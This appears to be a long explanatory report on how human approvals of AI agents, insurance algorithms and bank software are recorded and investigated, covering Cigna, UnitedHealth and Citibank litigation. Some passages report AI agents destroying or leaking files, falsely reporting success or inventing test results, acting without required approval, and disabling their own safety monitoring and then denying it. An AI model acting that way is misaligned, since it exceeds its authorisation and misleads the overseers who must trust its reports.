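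Counting approval clicks can therefore overrate some people's oversight and underrate others'. A developer who lets 50 commands run and then reads every changed line may know more about the work than one who approved each command separately. To credit the first developer, investigators need a record of the instructions, the agreed plan and the later review. But a later review can't undo some actions, such as the agent sending a password to someone else.

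### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when oversight fails, using 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Agents had wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Among the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

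The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, the software that runs its commands to 218, and user review to 105. The 105 break down into two overlapping groups:

- in 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes known as "YOLO mode";
- in 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do to their files.

In the first group, nobody reviewed the harmful action when it happened. The person had made one earlier decision to turn off approval prompts, often to avoid hundreds of them per session. An inquiry into such a case should examine that decision, including what the software displayed about the risk and whether the employer allowed prompts to be turned off.

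In the second group, the user may have assessed the request and still given uninformed approval. In one example, a user asked the Codex agent to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script and offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. Short commands can be just as opaque. Running "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Even with a perfect record of what either prompt displayed, an investigator would still have to work out the command's effect.

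Another reason to keep the log outside the agent's control is that the agent's own account is unreliable. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. One agent stated "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

The study can't show how often approval fails, because the researchers collected only reports of trouble and there is no count of the sessions in which users approved commands safely. Conspicuous disasters are also more likely than quiet leaks to be reported on a public forum. The researchers developed definitions by hand on 100 of the reports, an AI agent used those definitions to label most of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its labels. The reports do show that both failures occur in real use, and that the same missing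 facts mislead people at work as in the laboratory.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that asks for the user's decision at a better time, after the agent has made its changes but before they are final. It holds the changes in a temporary area, lists the files added, altered, renamed or deleted, and lets the user accept or discard them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks for permission before the agent reads a sensitive file, and names the file. Its journal records each of these requests, with the file and whether the user allowed or refused access.

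Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, and they stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject them. The reviewer therefore has the material facts and can refuse, but still has to recognise the unwanted change in the list.

### Approvals that no person gave

Asking the user for approval during a task is still a standard safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 did so. The paper argues that companies have converged on human decisions because nothing automatic is as reliable, but it also warns that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines". Widespread adoption is weak evidence that human decisions are more reliable, because a prompt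 also moves some of the responsibility to the customer, which may be another reason companies choose to ship it.

The review found no product that relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but practice has since moved in that direction. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier can block actions, and the user is asked to decide only in some circumstances, such as after three blocks in a row.

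An agent may act without human approval even when its settings require it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval", but it created an e-mail draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. The researchers discovered this from a field in the browser's developer console that marked the action as not requiring approval. An investigator who saw only the account's settings would have concluded that a person had agreed to the draft.

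Creating a draft does little harm. Michael and Roesner also could not inspect the software behind these products, which change often. But they found other gaps between apparent and actual control. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, did not let them set any permissions. Codex was clearer, with automatic review as a separate setting that is off by default.

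Automatic approvers also have to decide what the user's earlier words authorised. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not mention overwriting the project's shared history. The company calls such material "approval-shaped evidence". Many entries in ordinary approval logs would also fit that description.

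A single session can now contain actions that went ahead for quite different reasons. The decision record should say which one applied to each action:

- a person approved this particular action;
- a standing rule allowed it, in which case the record should name the rule, its author and its date;
- a classifier allowed it, in which case the record should include the classifier's version and the text it assessed;
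- the user had switched the checks off.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

Public bodies also use recommendation tools, and outsiders often learn how staff must respond to them only through disclosure requests. One example is the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. In a freedom-of-information case that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decided in November 2024, the department described IPIC as a set of business rules. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. The stated aim is to save staff from searching for the next case.

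The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool. The materials refer to recommendations about people's status under the EU Settlement Scheme, immigration bail conditions, and deportation. According to the group, officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. It argues that this design pushes officials towards acceptance.

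That argument is plausible, but the disclosed documents only describe a procedure. They do not show how often officials accept a recommendation, or how often they should. If officials rejected half of IPIC's suggestions, the extra box would not seem to deter them much.

The Home Office's description also suggests a defence. If accepting a recommendation only means opening a file to consider it, the reasons may come later, when an official decides what to do about the person. This defence depends on whether the official makes that decision afresh. With the recommended action already on the file, the official may simply carry it out.

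Whatever its effect on behaviour, the rule, like Solozobov's record format, leaves no reasons for agreeing in the audit trail. A person facing deportation after an accepted recommendation would be challenging a decision for which the tool required no explanation.

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) sets out the legal argument and draws on the group's own disclosure requests and one by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the algorithms unlawfully, and that the group had already won a complaint about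 the GPS tagging of migrants. The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on the new complaint.

### What companies and hospitals log

Building an event log can be quick. *Engaged AI Governance* describes a company that makes AI tools for industrial training and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers decided to prepare early. Two developers installed an open-source monitoring program in about 32 person-hours over two working days. A technical problem took up part of the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer delivery was due.

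The team was willing to do this work mainly because it wanted the logs for itself. Engineers had relied on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors, and now they could trace what the software had done. In a workshop, the staff rated logging as valuable, but they rated formal risk management, which they saw as serving auditors, as a poor use of effort.

This helps explain why the log identifies the customer organisation but not the individual reviewer. The program records the model's inputs, outputs, timing and cost, which help engineers find bugs. Engineers can usually fix a bug without knowing which employee accepted the output. Leaving out the reviewer breaks no rule at this company, but a customer that later had to prove who reviewed an output would need its own record.

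The company also planned to document its human oversight with screenshots and workflow diagrams. The case study covers one small firm that already held certifications in information security and AI management, and the firm's AI governance officer was one of the study's two authors. Less prepared firms may take longer or log less.

Hospitals face a similar problem with "ambient" AI, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician edits and signs the draft and is responsible for the final text. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) states that no established standards exist for audit trails of how such notes are produced. The article is an expert viewpoint, not a survey of hospitals' logs, and one of its five authors works for a company that sells these tools. Individual hospitals may keep good records without a common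 standard.

A signed note looks the same whether the clinician corrected the AI's draft or accepted an accurate one unread. Keeping the draft with the final version would at least show what the clinician changed. If nothing changed, investigators still couldn't tell whether the clinician had read the draft and found it accurate or signed it unread.

The investigator would also need earlier material to trace the source of a mistake. Biro and colleagues explain that a wrong note may result from a poor recording, a speech-recognition error, a statement the language model invented, or a layout that made the error hard to see. Suppose a note records that a patient takes 50 milligrams of a drug when she said 15. The mistake would appear to be the clinician's if the investigator had only the signed note, but the audio and transcript could show whether the software introduced the error when transcribing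 her speech or when writing the summary.

The display is especially hard to reconstruct here because the draft usually appears inside the hospital's electronic health record system, whose maker restricts what outside software can show and how clinicians can edit the draft. The same product can therefore look and behave differently in two hospitals. To let investigators redraw the screen, the hospital would have to store the version and settings of its record system, which the AI tool's vendor may never see, as well as the version of the note-writing tool.

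## Investigations and lawsuits over whether a person decided

A lawsuit can force an organisation to hand over records that outsiders otherwise never see, and can make reviewers answer questions under oath, but it takes years. Two American suits over automated insurance denials began in 2023 and neither has reached trial, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the two sides' allegations and replies. The fullest account of what approvers saw comes from a dispute over a bank's mistaken payment, which involved ordinary software.

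### Cigna's PxDx denials

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has used a claim review process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checks the test or treatment on a bill against the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If they don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna, called a medical director, signs off on the denial.

In March 2023 ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. It reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment through its PxDx system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed off the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10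 seconds to do 50 at a time".

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay in a letter signed by a medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The first letter included a doctor's name and a reason, as some state insurance laws require, but didn't show whether she had reviewed anything before signing.

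Six Cigna members rely on ProPublica's figures in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). They allege that PxDx made the decisions, although Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent all of that time on some claims and none on the rest, they could have given 30 seconds each to only 12,000 claims (4%), or a full minute each to only 6,000 (2%). If the average is right and covers all of the doctors' work, at least 98% of the claims had less than a minute of a doctor's time.

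The average can't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim, so a patient can't use it to prove that a doctor spent only a moment on hers. Doctors who spent 0.2 seconds on each of 299,000 claims and five minutes on each of the other 1,000 would also average 1.2 seconds. The 0.2 seconds is itself an average, taken from the former doctor's estimate of 10 seconds for 50 claims. A log of batch times has one start and one finish for each batch, so it contains no separate time for each claim.

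The meaning of the figure also depends on how Cigna measured the time, which the article doesn't explain. If timing started when a doctor opened the sign-off page, it would have missed any earlier work, such as looking through the list in another program.

A short time per claim also does not prove that the doctor gave the claims no thought. Suppose all 50 claims in a batch are for the same test and the same unlisted diagnosis. A doctor could consider once whether that diagnosis ever justifies the test and apply the answer to all 50. The doctor would then have assessed a general rule but not the individual patients. Whether this is enough depends on what the insurer promised or what the law requires.

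The number of denials gives a firmer limit on the time spent per claim, because it doesn't depend on the timer. Each month Cigna sends its medical directors a scorecard of the PxDx cases they have handled. According to ProPublica, one director's total for January and February 2022 was 121,000. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays in those months would have had just under ten seconds per claim. In that time, an experienced doctor might compare a diagnosis code with a familiar coverage policy, but could not read a patient's file. The calculation assumes that the scorecard counts denials, as former Cigna doctors said it does. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

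PxDx also raises the question of who made the real decision. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, which may have settled the outcome of most of those claims before a medical director received them. An investigator would therefore also want to know who approved the change and on what medical evidence.

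### Cigna's reply and the March 2025 ruling

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure.

Cigna defends itself more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarised its case. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says that PxDx sends mismatched claims to medical directors, who can approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna says they can do this efficiently because the coverage policies already reflect the medical evidence. The plaintiffs answer that this is superficial rubber-stamping and that each patient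 was owed an individual assessment. The two sides therefore disagree about which facts a doctor needed and how long the doctors spent reviewing claims.

In an earlier motion, Cigna (2024) relied on a statement to ProPublica by Alan Muney, its former chief medical officer, who helped develop PxDx. Muney said the process let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But in the same article he said that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", which is hard to reconcile with Cigna's account of what its medical directors did.

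In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" and held that this reading conflicted with the policy's plain language.

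He therefore allowed three plaintiffs to proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. Two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law, because state law reserves such denials for licensed clinicians. In allowing the state claim, Drozd cited the alleged 1.2 seconds, which had not yet been proved, as a reason why the doctors could not even have overseen the algorithm.

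Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatment. Even if Cigna broke its promise about who would decide, it could still have reached the right result.

Three of the six plaintiffs lost their PxDx-based claims because they had no PxDx denial letter. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had sent none for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so Drozd found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not been used on their insurance claims. For two of the three, Cigna's 2024 motion also cites benefit statements that give other reasons for refusal. One woman's plan did not cover the service, and Cigna had closed the other's claim after failing to receive her medical records.

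The inference from a missing letter is sound only if the software never fails to produce one, and Cigna supplied the evidence for that. Zhao's distinction between unaltered and complete records applies here. A separately kept list of every claim PxDx flagged would have been a better test, but patients cannot see such a list when deciding whether to sue.

Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleges that a 2016 denial letter indicated that PxDx had reviewed his claim, but Cigna denies having sent him a letter at that time.

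The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, and the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed in August, left two of the original six plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. They are coordinating the evidence-gathering with a similar suit in Connecticut. Both sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask permission to represent other Cigna members. The trial date is 30 November 2027. As of August 2026, the court had made no finding on how long Cigna's doctors spent on any claim.

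### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second lawsuit concerns patients who needed care in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. They had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews whether such stays should continue, and its staff use a tool called nH Predict.

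The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023 (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to deny care, and that it knew the model "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). They derive that figure from the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. It doesn't measure the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

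UnitedHealth rejects the premise. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps patients and care teams plan for future needs. On its account, two groups of staff handle each stay:

- about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but may not deny it;
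- about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who individually review any case that could end in a denial.

A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

Even if all of this is true, the tool could still influence denials. A coordinator who sees a prediction that a patient should be ready to leave on Friday may be more likely to refer the case that day, and may pass the prediction on to the medical director. The medical director, a physician, could then make every denial personally but see mainly the cases and facts selected because of the prediction. Or the medical director may never see the prediction and may decide from the clinical notes alone. A rule that only physicians may deny coverage is consistent with both possibilities. The staff numbers do not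 show how carefully the physicians reviewed cases, because that depends on how many cases they received.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the dispute is therefore about who decided, and the plaintiffs don't need to show that the tool's predictions were inaccurate.

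UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). She expected that splitting evidence-gathering into stages would cause delay and duplicate litigation, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

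The two sides kept arguing about which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. Elkins decided most of these disputes in March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The table lists the rulings most relevant to human review.

| Record | Must UnitedHealth produce it? | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Yes | Whether practice changed when the tool arrived in July 2019 |
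| Documents on the tool's design, goals and use | Yes | Whether the company meant it to replace doctors' decisions |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Yes | Whether staff could safely depart from the prediction |
| Documents of the company's AI Review Board about the tool | Yes | Who checked the tool, and what they found |
| Projected savings on post-acute care | Yes | What the company expected to gain |
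| The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool | No | Whether its predictions were sound |

The records on pay and discipline may be the most revealing, because they could show whether managers penalized coordinators for approving longer stays than the tool predicted. UnitedHealth had produced some of the staff records the plaintiffs wanted, but only for medical directors, and had objected to releasing disciplinary records. Elkins ordered it to produce both kinds of records for coordinators and medical directors, but denied the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees.

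She withheld the source code and data because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a broken promise about who decides. That is a reasonable reading of the contract claims. But without the code and data, the plaintiffs will find it hard to recalculate the scores and compare them with the staff's decisions, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County. Each patient's prediction, with evidence of who saw it and when, would be more useful here than the code.

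Comparing the years before and after 2019 also has a limit, because it may not isolate the effect of nH Predict. Elkins cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth says naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month the tool came into use, so the rise could be due to the tool, to naviHealth's staff and policies, or to both. Elkins treats material from before the change as possible circumstantial evidence, which seems right.

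UnitedHealth has produced part of what the plaintiffs want. By the time of the March order, it had named the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims, along with nine people involved in training. Elkins ruled that naming only those medical directors was insufficient, although UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage. She gave the company 21 days to comply and later allowed more time (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. Documents produced in discovery usually stay with the parties, so the public can't yet tell whether they include a record of what the physicians saw.

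### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Three people approved a transfer that instead sent them almost $900 million of Citibank's own money, enough to repay the loan in full just over three years before it was due.

Judge Jesse Furman explained how this happened in his 2021 judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Some lenders were leaving the loan, and the bank's software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay them what they were due while keeping the loan open for the others. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank.

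Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. To divert the principal, they had to set three fields on the screen ("PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND") to the wash account. The bank's manual explained this, but all three people believed the first field was enough, so the other two stayed unset. The final approver replied by e-mail that the payment looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

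The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount, and asked whether to continue. The person at the screen clicked "yes". The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the staff would have expected this warning if they had done everything correctly.

In an e-mail, the approver named the main risk and wrongly said the team had dealt with it, so these approvals were not rubber stamps in the sense used here. But the approval was uninformed, because the screen did not make it clear that the bank was about to send out roughly $900 million. The software was partly to blame, but so were the staff, who could have found the correct procedure in the manual.

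The case also shows why adding approvers may achieve little. If three people each independently missed one error in ten, all three would miss only one in 1,000. But if they share a misunderstanding about what a field does, the second and third people will also miss the errors that the first missed for that reason.

Furman could reconstruct all this because he had unusually good evidence: the e-mails, the manual, the text of the warning, an image of the screen and testimony from the people involved. The e-mail was especially valuable because, before anyone knew of the mistake, the approver had written down what he believed. A log with only three user names and times would have made the payment look well supervised.

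The lawsuit was about who could keep the money. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. They argued that they had taken the payments for a deliberate early repayment because the amounts matched what Revlon owed to the cent. Furman ruled in their favour in February 2021. In September 2022 an appeals court overturned that ruling because the debt was not yet due and the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have made inquiries. Its decision did not depend on how Citibank's staff had come to approve the payment.

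In the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the signers approved a transaction that only looked like a routine transfer.

People can also dispute whether an instruction was an approval at all. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one agent then falsely denied doing so.

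### Which missing record mattered most

| Case | What the known evidence establishes or suggests | The missing record that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx | The number of denials per doctor and, if the figure is right, an average time | What each doctor saw and opened for each claim, and which claims shared a batch |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | The company's stated rule that only physicians may deny coverage | Whether the prediction reached the physician, and in what form |
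| Citibank, Revlon | Who approved the payment, what they believed and what the screen showed | The total about to leave the bank, displayed before approval |
| Bybit | That the required people signed | A clear statement to the signers of what the transfer would do |
| OpenAI's agents | That the agents acted after routine instructions | The limits of what those instructions authorised |

In the two insurance cases, the missing records may exist among documents the public has not seen. Cigna's 2.1 million pages could include a log of the files its doctors opened. If Cigna kept no such log, the court will have to rely on monthly totals, average times and the doctors' memories of claims they approved years ago. The UnitedHealth dispute depends less on timing, because the time a physician spent on a case doesn't show whether they saw the tool's prediction or started from it.

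In the Citibank case, by contrast, the court had ample evidence of what the staff saw and believed, but the staff had lacked the one figure they needed. A line on the warning reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would probably have stopped the mistake, while better logging would only have made it easier to explain. Bybit's signers also needed the missing information before they acted.

A complete log of the instructions given to OpenAI's agents would not be enough if those instructions were vague. The person who gave them would have had to state beforehand which changes the agents could make without asking, and whether those included changes to the monitoring.

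## How to judge one approval after an incident

Investigators already know that the approval went wrong, and this can distort their judgement. They may rate the decision as worse because it had a bad result (outcome bias) and overestimate how predictable that result was (hindsight bias).

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient performance. Most of the feedback was about how the trainee had reached the decision, so the supervisors may not have noticed how much the outcome affected their scores.

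Outcome bias has also held up in a larger test. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reproduced a classic 1988 experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20. The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found over 800 articles on it, and reports that safety experts often blame it for poor accident investigations. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat the best-known experiment, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. Getting as much evidence as possible from people who don't know the result works against both biases.

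An investigator can do this by working in the following order:

1. Preserve the logs.
2. Rebuild the screen as it stood.
3. List the facts that would have changed a competent reviewer's mind.
4. Check which of those facts were visible, hidden or absent.
5. Compare the time the reviewer took with the least time needed to read them.
6. Compare the reviewer's conduct with their own usual pattern.
7. Give the same screen to fresh reviewers who do not know the outcome.
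8. Interview the reviewer last.

### Preserving the logs and rebuilding the screen

The investigator should start by copying the logs to storage that neither the reviewer nor the reviewer's managers can change. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* describes an American case, *Buchanan v. Metrolina Medical Associates*, in which a doctor discharged a patient who died the next day of a blood clot in the lung. Metadata proved that the doctor had added to the chart after the death, writing, among other things, that the patient had declined an electrocardiogram. Ordinary work can also destroy evidence, because some software keeps only the latest change to a record, as the law firm Hinshaw notes in *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two*.

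The copy should include the reviewer's other recent cases, for comparison, and anything that explains the log's codes. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, recommends getting the software's name, version and manual.

Malpractice lawyers have long experience with such logs. Electronic health record systems keep an access log, which Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, describe as a chronological record of who used the system, when, from where and what they did. Before these systems existed, a court deciding whether a doctor had read a particular note relied largely on whom it believed. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hosp* (2016), the Supreme Court, Monroe County, ordered the hospital to hand over its log. The plaintiff wanted to find out whether the attending physician had reviewed a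 patient's records before the patient left the emergency department.

Investigators can also use a log to check whether the rest of the file is genuine. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a man had lost his lower leg after foot surgery. The hospital had already produced more than 1,400 pages of records and argued that the log would only duplicate them. New York's Appellate Division ordered it to produce the log for the first 17 days, partly because his lawyers could then check that the pages were complete and unaltered. Vargas won his case, though Tewfik and colleagues say it is unclear how much the log contributed. They also describe a hospital that put the cost of producing one patient's metadata at $250,000, which is a good reason to design a decision record before anyone needs it.

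The investigator then reconstructs what the approver saw on the screen. A printout of the file is a poor substitute. *Caution* (2016), an article on electronic evidence, warns that printed health records often fail to match the electronic ones. An investigation can also depend on whose display was recorded. When Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the co-pilot flying the aircraft sat on the right, but the flight recorder had stored the speed displayed on the left and not the one in front of him. The French investigators asked regulators to require recordings of both sides and a camera facing the instrument panel.

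Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, rebuilt part of a past display from ordinary logs to find out how full doctors' inboxes had been when an alert about a patient's medication arrived. They collected every message each doctor had received in the previous year and removed those the doctor had finished with by the date of the alert. To find out what the log codes meant, they created simulated patients, had a doctor open parts of those patients' records, and looked for the matching log entries. A bank could decode its own logs in the same way, using an invented applicant.

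### Deciding which facts mattered

After an incident, almost anything in the file can seem important, so the investigator should give the full file to a competent person who has not heard about the complaint and ask what they would need to know before deciding whether to approve.

A reviewer who knows how a case turned out can be accused of bias, as happened in an American trial. In 2018 a radiologist working at night from Thailand read the scans of David Bochenek, a 74-year-old who had fallen down the stairs in Georgia, and reported that his spine was normal for his age. A doctor removed Bochenek's neck brace, and he lost the use of his arms and legs. Another radiologist later reported possible fractures. According to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist's quick CT read convince jury*, defence lawyers argued that the second radiologist was biased by already knowing that Bochenek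 had done badly. The jury still found for the family, in a $15.5 million verdict, but a reviewer who didn't know the outcome would have avoided the objection.

The list should be short, because no reviewer can read everything. Tewfik and colleagues report that no American statute or precedent settles how much of a large electronic record a clinician must review.

For each fact on the list, the investigator notes whether it was visible without any action, visible only after a click, or absent from every screen the reviewer could reach. If it took a click, the panel's label matters, because "Documents (2)" gives a reviewer much less reason to click than "2 documents not read".

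### Reading time and usual conduct

Bochenek's lawyers also cited the time log, which showed that the radiologist had read two of the scans in about five minutes, and a study from New Zealand in which the average radiologist took over 15. Many competent readers are faster than average, so the average is a poor benchmark. The investigator should instead ask several competent people to find the material facts on the rebuilt screen as quickly as they can, and use the fastest time. A reviewer who spent less time than that almost certainly didn't read those facts, but a longer time is only weak evidence that they did.

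Dividing the time by the number of items can mislead as well. In a Florida case that ended in a $2 million settlement, a radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, which the lawyer for the patient's side presented as half a second per image. The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin (2020) objects that radiologists scroll through scans much as people watch a film, and that there is no standard for how long they should take. Researchers quoted in Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* argue that without such a standard "the jury lacks a yardstick", and that time per image has no bearing on the quality of care.

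The ACR Bulletin mentions a study of five radiologists who made more major errors when they read faster than their own normal speed. This is a reason to compare reviewers with their own record on cases of similar type and length. If a loan officer opens the payslips in 95 of 100 similar cases but not in this one, something about this case or this screen probably led them to skip the payslips. If the officer never opens payslips, the habit affects many other applicants, and the investigator should ask whether managers knew about it.

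Log times are less exact than they look. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies that relied on such logs, and only eight reported checking their measures. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with the notes of observers in the clinic. The two records of when a doctor logged in typically differed by only 0.2 minutes, but the standard deviation was 1.5 minutes. Times this accurate can put the events of a morning in order, but they are too rough to measure a gap of seconds between events timed by two different clocks.

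The investigator should also look beyond the minutes around the click. Of the 799 alerts that Amroze and colleagues followed, 208 led to immediate action by the doctor and another 330 to action by the end of the next day. A log that stopped after five minutes would have missed those 330. Entries for other patients can also help. *Hard-to-Dispute Evidence Shows EPs Were Not Negligent* (2017) describes a patient who blamed a bad outcome on a two-hour wait in an emergency department. The log cleared the doctor by showing that, during the wait, the doctor had been treating several patients who were more urgent or had waited longer.

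### Fresh reviewers and the interview

The investigator can now test whether other competent people would have made the same decision from the same screen. Reviewers who haven't seen the case should receive it among ordinary ones, with the usual queue and buttons, and without knowing that anyone has complained. If they knew it was a test, they would probably check more carefully than the original reviewer had reason to.

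A small panel gives only a rough answer. If 16 of 20 fresh reviewers make the same decision, the true share among all such reviewers could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. That is still enough to show the decision was not unusual.

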